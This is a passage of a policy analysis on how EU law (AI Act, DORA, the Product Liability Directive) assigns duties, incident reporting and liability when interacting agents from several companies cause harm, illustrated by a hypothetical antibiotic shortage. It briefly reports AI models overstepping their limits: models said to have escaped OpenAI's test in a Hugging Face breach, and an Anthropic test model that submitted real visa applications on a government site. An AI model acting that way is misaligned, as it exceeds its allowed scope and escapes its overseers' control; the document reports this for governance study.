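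Providers cannot easily foresee how every possible counterpart to their agents will behave. Nugteren does not think they should have to test every combination, but she warns that as connections between agents become common, providers will find it harder to call interaction risks unforeseeable. She suggests that providers consider how their agents behave under competitive pressure, with conflicting instructions, and alongside systems with different goals.

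On this reading, Article 9 could have prevented much of the antibiotic shortage. Even without access to lab B's agent, the start-up could have tested its own agent against a simulated seller that kept changing its offer, and would probably have seen the repeated cancellations. It could then have told the agent to ignore small price changes, or to keep an order until a replacement was certain. In this case, the agent's absence from Annex III matters more than the Act's focus on individual providers.

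Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. Under Article 72(2), this includes analysing, "where relevant", its interaction with other AI systems. The start-up would have to examine how its agent dealt with the wholesaler's and carrier's agents. The pricing tool is not an AI system, so the specific duty to analyse interactions would not cover it, although the start-up might still need to examine the tool's effect on its agent's performance. Nugteren points out that each provider analyses only its own system's interactions, and that the Act has no mechanism for providers to share what they find.

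| Company | Duties now | If all three agents were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up (purchasing agent) | Bans and transparency rules | Assess repeated cancellations, monitor dealings with the other agents, make agreements with lab A and the pricing company |
| Lab B (sales agent) | The same, plus duties for its model | Assess the early release of reserved stock, monitor dealings with the other agents, make an agreement with the pricing company |
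| Provider of the carrier's agent | Bans and transparency rules, plus model duties only if it also counts as the model's provider | Assess the loss of delivery slots, monitor dealings with the other agents, make agreements with its suppliers |
| Pricing company | None under the Act | Help each provider comply under its agreement |

Even in the last column, some risks are nobody's responsibility. Each provider would examine its own agent's part in the cycle, but none would have to test the three agents and the pricing tool together. The start-up could add a second source of prices to protect the hospital, but it would not have to find out how many other companies relied on the first. The pricing company would not have to check whether its tool wrongly counted agents' repeated enquiries as a rise in demand. Model providers' systemic-risk duties would cover these risks only if the shortage depended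 on a model's advanced capabilities.

### Is better interpretation enough?

The Commission is right about classification, and it has left room for the AI Office to take further steps. Nugteren's reading of Article 9 shows that good guidance could achieve a lot without a change in the law. But guidance cannot make the purchase of medicines a high-risk use, because the list in Annex III is exhaustive. It also cannot give the pricing company a general duty to assess risks, because the Act imposes no such duty on that company.

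Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift to what they call the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. It divides a task into steps, assigns them to agents, settles conflicts between them, pauses for human approval and detects agents stuck in a loop. The proposal suits a company that runs many agents, because it controls the software and can stop everything from one place. The Act already partly allows for this, because if the combined product is one high-risk system, its provider must assess the coordinating software as part of it.

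No such layer connects the hospital, the wholesaler and the carrier, whose agents exchange offers without any company coordinating all three. The start-up's own software could still detect that its agent had cancelled the same order five times. Hacker and Holweg also propose a "traffic light" system in contract law, under which an agent's freedom to act would depend on the operational risk of the task. Requiring human approval under such a system before an agent cancelled an order for essential medicine could stop the cycle, whether or not Annex III listed the agent.

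In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the problem is more basic, because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. They call this approach artifact-centric, because it regulates discrete models and systems and can miss risks that appear only once agents are operating. They also see a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is spread over so many companies that disclosure between them is not enough.

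Their criticism is strongest on roles and boundaries, because the table shows several companies with partial duties and nobody responsible for the result. The criticism is weaker on stability, since Articles 9 and 72 require providers to keep reassessing a high-risk system after sale. But most agents are not high-risk, so their providers do not have to do this.

Gardhouse and Oueslati raise a further problem with human oversight. Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state, but an agent that places orders may have no safe state. If the hospital's staff stopped their agent just after a cancellation, they would have no antibiotics on order. The start-up could reduce this risk by making the agent keep its last confirmed order until it had another. But lab B's agent might already have released the stock, and Article 14 does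 not require the start-up's stop button to work on that agent.

Nannini and colleagues take a position between the Commission and its critics. They accept that agents strain the Act's assumptions, but want providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, the systems it connects to, the data it moves and the people it affects. For the start-up, that list would include at least the pricing tool. Much will also depend on the technical standards that spell out the high-risk duties, which European standards bodies aimed to finish in late 2026. Under the draft standard on risk management, providers are to take an agent's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, a think tank, nevertheless concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Oueslati co-wrote both that assessment and *Regulating AI Agents*,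 so the two are not independent.

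## What can the AI Office see of how agents depend on one another?

The AI Office can learn a lot about individual models but very little about the connections between products. Even if every provider kept the list of connected systems that Nannini and colleagues recommend, the Act would not require anyone to send the lists to the office or compare them across companies.

### What reaches the AI Office

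The AI Office gets a model's technical documentation only if it asks for it, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53* page. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a law firm's summary, adds that the documentation must describe the type and nature of the AI systems that can use the model. Lab A could meet this requirement by writing that its model is suitable for purchasing agents, without naming the start-up that built one.

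Under the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), signatories provide documentation to the office on request. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that, under the safety chapter, they must also send the office a report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards before releasing the model.

| Source of information | When the AI Office gets it | What it reveals about dependencies |
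|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | On request | The kinds of system a model suits, but not the actual products |
| Safety reports under the Code | Before a signatory releases a model | The systemic risks of that model, possibly including interactions the provider foresaw |
| Serious-incident reports | Within days of an incident | The links involved in one failure, if the provider knows them |
| Answers to formal requests | When the Commission asks | Whatever is relevant to one provider's compliance |
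| Scientific panel's advice | At irregular intervals | What members know from research and hearings |
| EU database of high-risk systems | From December 2027 at the earliest | Who provides a system and what it is for |

The Act's original list of entries for the database, in Annex VIII, has no separate field for the model a system runs on or the tools it calls. Most agents would not be in the database anyway, because they are not high-risk.

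The AI Office therefore has no regular source of information on which agents run on which model, which tools they share, or how often agents of different companies deal with each other. Companies hold some of this information. The start-up knows which model and pricing tool it chose. Lab A can see which accounts use its model, though it may not see a customer that buys access through a cloud company. The pricing company sees the name of each application that calls its tool, but not the model behind it.

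The AI Office could probably collect some of this information itself. The number of business users is one of the criteria for classifying a model, which gives the Commission a reason to ask labs about their customers. Asking labs would not work for open-weight models, because anyone can run them without telling the developer. The office's powers over model providers also don't extend to the pricing company.

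### A thousand agents, one model and one tool

Suppose 200 firms each sell five agents to hospitals and their suppliers. Of these 1,000 agents, 600 run on lab A's model and 800 call the same pricing tool, and none of them has a backup. The market still looks very diverse, because no firm has more than 0.5% of it.

| What fails | Agents that stop | Share of all agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 600 | 60% |
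| The pricing tool | 800 | 80% |
| Both at the same time | 800 to 1,000 | 80% to 100% |

The last row is a range because the two totals don't determine how many agents rely on both components. The totals add up to 1,400 across 1,000 agents, so at least 400 agents rely on both. If exactly 400 do, all 1,000 agents stop when both components fail. If all 600 agents on lab A's model also call the tool, 800 stop. If those 600 are as likely to use the tool as any other agents, 480 rely on both and 920 stop (600 + 800 − 480).

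Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the percentage market shares and has a maximum of 10,000. The index for this market is 200 × 0.5² = 50 when shares are counted by seller, but at least 60² = 3,600 when they are counted by model.

Reports from individual firms would not show this, even if they were completely accurate. If every model is down on 1% of days, each firm reports that its model works 99% of the time, and an average of 10 agents across the market are down because of their models. The figures would be the same if all 200 firms used different models that failed independently. But 600 agents would stop together three or four times a year in the concentrated market and practically never in the other, where 120 models would have to fail on the same day.

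A national authority would see little more than a single firm does. If the 200 firms were spread evenly over the EU's 27 countries, each authority would have about seven of them, with 37 agents in total.

Outages are also easier to notice than wrong outputs. If the pricing tool stays online but returns a wrong price, 800 agents may act on it at once while every firm's monitoring shows a working connection. These numbers are invented, and real agents may have backups, but finding out how many do, and whether the backups run on the same model, would require combining the firms' records.

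### How financial supervisors find critical suppliers

Banks have a similar problem with cloud computing, since many apparently separate banks may rely on the same data centre. To address this, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since January 2025 required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, so it can include suppliers that the firm has no contract with.

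*The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, describes how supervisors use the registers. ESMA and its counterparts for banking and insurance collected the data, then worked with national supervisors to assess each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers that looked critical could respond before the authorities made a final decision.

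In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 critical suppliers. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) names the European Banking Authority as lead overseer for all of them. The Banking Authority can demand information, inspect suppliers and make recommendations. A supplier must follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service.

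DORA has therefore produced a list of shared dependencies within a year of taking effect, but it is too early to say whether overseeing those suppliers prevents failures. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in 2025, about a third of which affected more than one country. Failures at third parties caused almost a third of all the incidents, according to PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality*. The direct effects on customers were generally limited. Examinations of the critical suppliers had yet to begin in 2025, so these figures are a baseline for judging the new oversight.

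Regulators may struggle to get access to suppliers outside Europe. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the Dora list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers. The same difficulty would arise with American AI labs.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and there is no timetable for adding them, but officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also says this could eventually happen.

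### What a register of agents would miss

Hospitals and wholesalers are not financial firms, so DORA does not apply to the antibiotic supply. But if the hospital, the wholesaler and the carrier had to keep the same kind of register, and their suppliers passed on the necessary details, the pricing company would appear in all three registers. It would appear even though it makes no AI, because DORA covers digital services of every kind. In this respect DORA suits agent ecosystems better than the AI Act does.

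The registers would still leave out the cycle of cancellations. The wholesaler sells medicines to the hospital, not a digital service, so the hospital would have no reason to list the wholesaler's agent. Registers record who supplies whom, but an agent can also deal with a customer, a competitor or a stranger.

Contracts are also a poor guide to how agents depend on one another, because agents can connect to new tools while running. A register that companies update once a year would miss tools that an agent started and stopped using between updates. Nobody has a complete list of the companies that run agents either, whereas financial supervisors start with a known set of licensed firms.

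### Identifiers, certificates and logs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes technical systems that could supply some of the missing information. It compares agents to drivers, because training can make each driver safer but traffic also needs lights, roundabouts and number plates.

Their proposal for tracing agents has three parts:

- **Identity binding** links an agent or its actions to a legal person, after checking that person's identity. A number plate does this for a car.
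- **Certification** lets someone make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access or how much autonomy it has.
- **An agent ID** identifies one running copy of an agent and holds information about it, including its certificates.

The ID applies to a single running copy because two copies of the same product may have different users, tools and memories. If the hospital's agent carried an ID, the wholesaler could check who was responsible for it before releasing stock. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents could refuse to deal with uncertified counterparts, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites.

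The most useful certificate for a supervisor would state which model and tools an agent uses. Agent2Agent's signed cards don't show this. An ID that named only the owner would help a supervisor trace a cancelled order to the hospital, but not count the 600 agents that run on lab A's model.

Interaction logs would also show the dealings between agents. Each company's log might record the time, the other agent's ID, the tools called and the result. If the hospital and the wholesaler used the same reference number for an order, a supervisor could match their records and see each cancellation followed by a new offer. Weekly totals would show how often the two companies' agents dealt with each other, but not the speed or order of events.

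Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs are useful only if others recognise them, and that someone can strip identifying data from a message, as a criminal would have good reason to do. Such evasion is less of a problem for measuring concentration, because a supervisor who knows what most large, law-abiding companies use can find the biggest shared dependencies. Reid and colleagues nevertheless count agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

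The Agentic AI Foundation maintains the protocol standards but is not placed to monitor the traffic, because it does not carry it. Messages normally pass directly between the companies' software. Some intermediaries do see traffic, such as a marketplace where agents trade, a payment network or a company that runs a gateway to many tools. They could report sudden rises in cancellations or repeated requests, but each would see only what passed through its own service.

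*Algorithmic Convergence and Systemic Stability*, a user's post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, suggests watching for agents that begin to behave alike. This could reveal a shared component that no register lists. It would also produce false alarms, for example when agents behave alike because they have all read the same accurate news. A commenter asked whether providers, deployers, sector regulators or the AI Office should do this monitoring, and the Act doesn't assign it to any of them.

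### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

A consumer's agent may book medical appointments or compare loans, so a central store of agents' activity logs would let officials, or a thief, follow a person's life in detail. Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action, or merely confirm that a real person is responsible. But the intermediary would itself be an attractive target. A supervisor measuring concentration would do better to collect no personal data, since it needs to know only which companies, models and tools are involved.

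Companies may also object that their choice of model is a trade secret, and that a lab's customer list is valuable to its competitors. Financial firms have the same concern, but under DORA they give their registers to supervisors, who publish only the list of critical suppliers. The AI Office already has to protect confidential information. A register showing that 800 agents depend on one tool would also be a security risk, because an attacker could use it to choose a target. That is a good reason to restrict access to the register and to keep detailed logs with the companies until a supervisor needs them.

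Cost may be the hardest objection to overcome politically. The European Union justified the July 2026 amendments partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and a new reporting duty for thousands of small companies would add to the burden it is trying to reduce. Much of the work would already be part of good engineering, since a start-up that can't list its agent's tools can hardly test or secure it. But reporting every change in a standard format would cost more than keeping an internal list.

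A supervisor could avoid most of this burden by asking large suppliers first. In the example, one report from lab A and one from the pricing company would provide the figures of 600 and 800, without paperwork for the 200 firms. But lab A's customer accounts and the pricing company's application names might not match, in which case the supervisor couldn't tell whether a double failure would stop 800 agents or all 1,000. With common identifiers, the supervisor could work this out and ask the firms whose agents use both components about backups.

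## Who reports and who answers when a failure spans several providers?

After the antibiotic shortage, the authorities would need to hear from the companies involved, and a patient who went without treatment might want compensation. The AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents but gives victims no right to damages, so they have to rely on product liability law or national civil law.

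### Two reporting channels

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

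Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. This duty is broader than their duty to assess systemic risks, because it applies whether or not the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities. Lab A might therefore have to report the antibiotic shortage even if it had good reason to leave shortages out of its risk assessment.

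Article 73 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission.

If the AI Office has exclusive competence over the system, the report goes to the AI Office instead under Article 75(1a). The AI Office then passes the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. For an American lab with a representative in Ireland, that would be the Irish authority, even if the harm occurred in a Polish hospital. Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to tell the Polish authority.

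The Act requires model providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice adds deadlines for its signatories, which largely match those in Article 73. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, sets out the Code's deadlines.

| Harm | Model provider under the Code | High-risk system provider under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
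| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and both channels allow an incomplete first report. Under the Code, a signatory sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any related near misses the signatory has detected.

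The reporting deadline under Article 73 runs from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, while the deadline under the Code runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A lab that supplies a model to thousands of businesses may not find out about its model's involvement for months, if ever.

### Article 73 applies, but to nobody yet

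Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But its reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, so it should have no practical effect until the delayed high-risk rules start. Those rules start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt from the duty to report incidents for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recital to the regulation extends this exemption to new units of the same type and model. A company could therefore sell an agent in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without having to report incidents. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the design has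 not changed.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for consultation that September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but none seems to have appeared. The duty does not yet apply, so the Commission still has time to change the text.

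### What if no agent malfunctions?

A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The link can be indirect. This rule works well when one company's system clearly did the damage, as in the Hugging Face breach, which Herbosch considers reportable. In that case, OpenAI's models had escaped from OpenAI's own test.

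Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance assumes a single system and a single event behind each incident. They want it to recognise that harm can come from interaction between systems and build up over many small events. They also mistakenly describe the guidance as legally binding from August 2026, when only Article 73 itself binds companies.

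The Act's wording leaves room for their interpretation. Article 3(49) covers an "incident or malfunctioning", so a malfunction isn't required. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft guidance's examples include unexpected behaviour as well as downtime and misclassification. An agent that cancels the same order dozens of times is behaving unexpectedly, even if each cancellation follows its instructions.

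Causation is harder to establish. Under a common legal test, a defendant's conduct caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the original hospital case, the harm depended on the conduct of several companies. The cycle would have stopped if the hospital's agent had kept its order, the wholesaler's agent had kept the stock reserved, or the pricing tool had held its price steady. Each company could fairly say that another could have prevented the shortage, but that would not excuse it from reporting.

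With more agents, the same test can fail to identify any provider as a cause. Suppose 80 hospitals use similar purchasing agents from different providers. All 80 agents start cancelling orders repeatedly, and 50 would have been enough to make the wholesaler's deliveries collapse. Every provider can truthfully say that the shortage would have happened without its product, even though the agents together caused it. The guidance could solve this by stating that a material contribution to the harm is enough for a report, even if the harm would have occurred anyway.

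Even with the right legal test, someone has to work out what each agent contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested automated methods for doing this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Nugteren reports that the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent responsible for a failed task and 14.2% for finding the step where it went wrong. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

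AI models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to what an investigator could achieve today. But the researchers had the complete logs, which no company in the hospital case would have. They were also looking for a single agent at fault, and getting better at that doesn't help if the fault lies in how several agents respond to each other. Investigators of such a failure would do better to replay the events, changing one agent's behaviour at a time, to see which changes break the cycle.

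### The hospital shortage as a timeline

Suppose the shortage begins on Monday 1 March 2027. If someone combined every company's records, the first few seconds might look like this:

| Time | Event | Whose records show it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The tool lowers the antibiotic's price from €10.00 to €9.90 | Pricing company |
| 09:00:02 | The hospital's agent cancels its order and asks for new bids | Hospital and start-up |
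| 09:00:03 | The wholesaler's agent releases the reserved stock and consults the tool | Wholesaler and lab B |
| 09:00:04 | The carrier's agent gives up the delivery slot and consults the tool | Carrier and its agent's provider |
| 09:00:05 | The tool treats the enquiries as a change in demand and moves the price again | Pricing company |

The hospital also sees the prices it receives and the wholesaler's new offers, but not why either changed. The wholesaler sees a customer that keeps cancelling. The pricing company sees what looks like a busy morning. Lab A may have kept its model's input and output text, but it has no reason to connect that text with a patient.

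On 3 March the hospital runs out of the antibiotic, and a patient with a blood infection suffers lasting organ damage. On 5 March the staff find the cancellations in the agent's log and call the start-up. The start-up investigates and tells lab A on 12 March that the lab's model was involved.

Under current law, the start-up has no duty to report to anyone, because a purchasing agent is not high-risk. Lab A does if its model poses systemic risk. Because the patient suffered serious harm to health, lab A, as a signatory of the Code, would have until 27 March to report, 15 days after it learned of its model's involvement. If the patient had died, the deadline would have been 22 March. But the start-up didn't have to call lab A, and if it hadn't, lab A's 15 days might never have started.

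According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must look for incidents themselves by monitoring sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report them. A newspaper story about the hospital might therefore reach lab A, but it would probably describe a shortage of antibiotics and might not mention AI.

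The position would be different if all three agents were high-risk and their rules were already in force:

| Company | Duty to report today | Additional duty if the agents were high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | None | To the national authority where the incident occurred, by 20 March |
| Lab A | To the AI Office, once it knows its model was involved | None |
| Lab B | The same as lab A | To the AI Office, for its sales agent |
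| Provider of the carrier's agent | None, unless it also provides a model with systemic risk | Normally to a national authority |
| Pricing company | None | None |

The hospital would have a reporting duty too. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The hospital would therefore have to inform the start-up, but it might not think of contacting lab B or the carrier's provider, whose agents it doesn't use.

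Nugteren concludes that no authority would receive a complete picture, because each provider reports only what its own logs show and the reports go to different places. The second reason is slightly overstated, since national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so all the reports in the right-hand column could eventually reach it. Someone at the Commission would still have to notice that the reports concerned the same event. Even then, the pricing company's records would be missing, as would the near misses at other hospitals, where staff stepped in before anyone was harmed.

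Article 73 also requires each provider to investigate its own system and to inform the authorities before altering it in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects the evidence in that provider's system, but the pricing company has no such duty and could correct its tool on 2 March, making the cycle impossible to reproduce.

### When one agent protects the electricity grid

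Suppose an electricity network operator uses an agent that disconnects customers when a power line is about to overload. Other companies' agents charge large batteries whenever electricity is cheap, and they all use the same price-forecasting tool. One evening the forecast price falls, thousands of batteries start charging at once, and the operator's agent disconnects a district to protect the line. Demand drops, the forecast price falls further, the remaining batteries charge faster, and the agent disconnects another district.

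The network operator's agent should count as a safety component in critical infrastructure, and therefore as high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent danger. From December 2027 its provider would have to report to the national authority, unless the agent was already on the market and its design had not changed significantly. The provider would have this duty even if lab B had made both the agent and its model, because critical infrastructure is one of the exceptions to the AI Office's exclusive competence. Lab B would then report on its agent to the national authority and on its model to the AI Office.

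The batteries' agents only try to buy cheap electricity, so they would probably not count as safety components. The amended Article 6 includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, but these agents did not fail in the usual sense. Their providers might have nothing to report even though their agents caused the overload, and the authority would hear mainly about the one agent that was trying to contain it.

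The deadline is also open to dispute, because the two-day limit applies to disruption that is "serious and irreversible". If engineers restore power after six hours, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The provider would then have ten days to report if someone had died, or 15 if someone had suffered serious harm to health. It might not have to report a blackout that harmed nobody and damaged nothing.

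Article 73(9) also limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental-rights duties when the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but the energy or cybersecurity regulator may then hold the only detailed account of how an AI agent behaved. Fundamental-rights reports will also be rare if the draft guidance stands, since only significant, large-scale infringements would count, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025).

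### Who compensates the patient?

Reporting an incident does not make a company liable for it. The Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal questions whether this will hold in practice. A provider's frank analysis of what its model did wrong could help a claimant if it reached a court, which gives companies an incentive to play down their part in a shared failure.

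For the patient, the most important law is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. It expressly treats software as a product, so the provider of an AI system can be liable as its manufacturer. The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless.

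A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the foreseeable effects on it of other products, including connected ones, that people can be expected to use with it. This test suits interaction between agents better than much of the AI Act does. A court could find the purchasing agent defective if it followed its instructions but could not cope with ordinary price changes from a connected tool. It is less clear whether a hospital that only buys from the wholesaler's agent "uses" that agent together with its own.

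The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, if the component makes the whole product defective and the product's manufacturer controlled or consented to its inclusion. Lab A's model would be a component of the purchasing agent. The pricing tool could be one too, because the directive counts digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as, in the recitals' example, live traffic data for a navigation system. The pricing company may therefore be liable under the directive, even though it has no duties under the AI Act.

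Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If a court found the start-up, lab B and the pricing company all liable for €300,000 in damage, the patient could collect everything from lab B, which would then try to recover a share from the others under national law. If the start-up had gone bankrupt, lab B rather than the patient would bear the loss of the start-up's unpaid share. A company also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party contributed to the damage.

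Joint liability helps only after the patient proves that at least one product was defective. If the court decides that every product was as safe as people could expect, there is no liability to share.

*Srinivasan*, writing mainly about American law, points out that a court cannot divide fault between companies without a record of what passed between their agents. The usual rules on components also assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, while an agent may choose another company's agent during a task. Under the EU directive, a start-up that deliberately connected a pricing tool clearly consented to it, but it is similarly unclear whether the start-up consented to every tool its agent finds for itself.

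Under the directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can then rebut that presumption. But disclosure comes from defendants, and a patient who has never heard of the pricing company would not know to sue it.

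### What the withdrawn directive left open

The hospital cannot use the Product Liability Directive to recover what it spent on emergency supplies. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they don't use solely for professional purposes. Purely financial losses are excluded. The directive applies to manufacturers and others who supply products, so a claim that the wholesaler used its agent carelessly would fall under national law.

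The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims like these, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output or its failure to produce one. Without it, fault-based claims depend on 27 national legal systems, with different rules on proof and financial loss. If a shortage affected hospitals in several countries, their claims could have different outcomes even if they relied on the same logs.

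However, the proposal would not have solved the hospital's problem. The presumption applied only after the claimant had established that the defendant was at fault, and every company here may have taken reasonable care. The proposal's disclosure rules would not have covered the purchasing agent, because it is not high-risk.

Srinivasan suggests several ways for legislators to allocate liability when agents from different companies combine without anyone's direct approval. One is a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. If a travel agency's agent hired five others to book a trip, the agency's customers would then have an obvious company to sue. The hospital, wholesaler and carrier have no coordinating agent, so joint liability would help the patient more. But it could be harsh on a small company that contributed little, and might discourage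 it from connecting its agent to others.

### Could the companies investigate together?

Nugteren wants the Commission and the AI Office to develop guidance on joint investigations. The guidance would specify when providers should work together, the minimum information they should share, and the AI Office's role when an incident crosses borders. Voluntary pilots would come first and would cover, among other things, how much to publish after an investigation. Starting with pilots is sensible because nobody yet knows which records investigators need most.

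The weakness of voluntary cooperation is that the company with the most to hide can refuse. In the hospital case, if several wholesalers were involved, sharing their logs with each other could also breach competition law, because the logs contain prices, bids and stock levels. Companies could avoid this by sending their logs to a neutral investigator who publishes only the findings.

An American case shows why combined records are useful. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a model that Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic could see what its model had sent, but the department had to confirm that its systems had not been compromised. The White House's AI task force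 has since assigned an official to design a process for labs to report incidents to the federal government. Like the EU's channels, this process relies on the lab to come forward.

### Letting outsiders report

A hospital pharmacist or a researcher might notice that AI purchasing agents from several companies started cancelling orders on the same morning. Nugteren wants a way for such people to tell the authorities, as do Fernández Ashman and colleagues, who stress that it should be confidential. Both are right that the draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't provide one.

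Outsiders have a channel to model providers under the Code, and Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a market surveillance authority. But a complainant must have grounds to think that someone has broken the Act, and the pharmacist may have none. A channel for incidents would need to accept reports that describe a harmful pattern and the products involved without accusing anybody.

The main drawback is that the AI Office, which has limited staff, would have to spend time sorting through weak or mistaken reports. A short form with fields for the time, the products and the observed effect would filter out some of them. The Office could also look first at reports from several unconnected organisations that describe the same pattern. Of the proposals discussed here, this one would probably need the fewest resources, and it would work even if every provider believed that its own agent was not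 at fault.

### An investigator who does not assign blame

Aviation offers a more ambitious model. Under Regulation (EU) No 996/2010, each member state has an independent authority that investigates air accidents to prevent future ones, not to determine blame or liability. Its investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders, whichever company owns them. The law protects witnesses' statements from most uses outside safety investigations, although a court or another competent authority can allow disclosure. The authority publishes its findings, and anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to report what they have done or explain why they have done nothing.

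This approach suits failures that span several companies, because an air accident can also involve an airline, a manufacturer, a maintenance firm and air traffic control, each of which did something that seemed reasonable. A similar investigator for AI could obtain the pricing company's records, recommend that the tool stop counting repeated enquiries as demand, and advise all three providers to make their agents keep an order until they have a replacement. Companies might speak more openly to such a body than to the AI Office, which can fine them, so it would be awkward to make the investigator part of the AI Office.

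Victims may object that secrecy harms them by protecting companies. Aviation investigators partly avoid this problem by publishing the facts of an accident while protecting what people told them in confidence. The patient could use a published account of the cancellation cycle to decide whom to sue, then ask the court for evidence.

Air accidents are rare and easy to recognise, while agents may cause thousands of small failures a day, so the investigator would need a high threshold for opening a case. Final reports on air accidents often take a year or more. AI companies may replace their models several times in that period, so a preliminary account within weeks would be more useful.

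Large aircraft must carry flight recorders, but the law requires no equivalent for most agents. Srinivasan proposes a duty to log every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. If companies used common agent identifiers, an investigator could match their records. Logging every exchange in full would be expensive and intrusive, but companies could keep detailed records for a short time and preserve them when someone reports an incident. If a start-up deletes its logs after 30 days, an investigator who arrives on day 40 cannot obtain them, even with a legal right to demand them.

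## Would the Digital Services Act's systemic-risk rules fit agent ecosystems?

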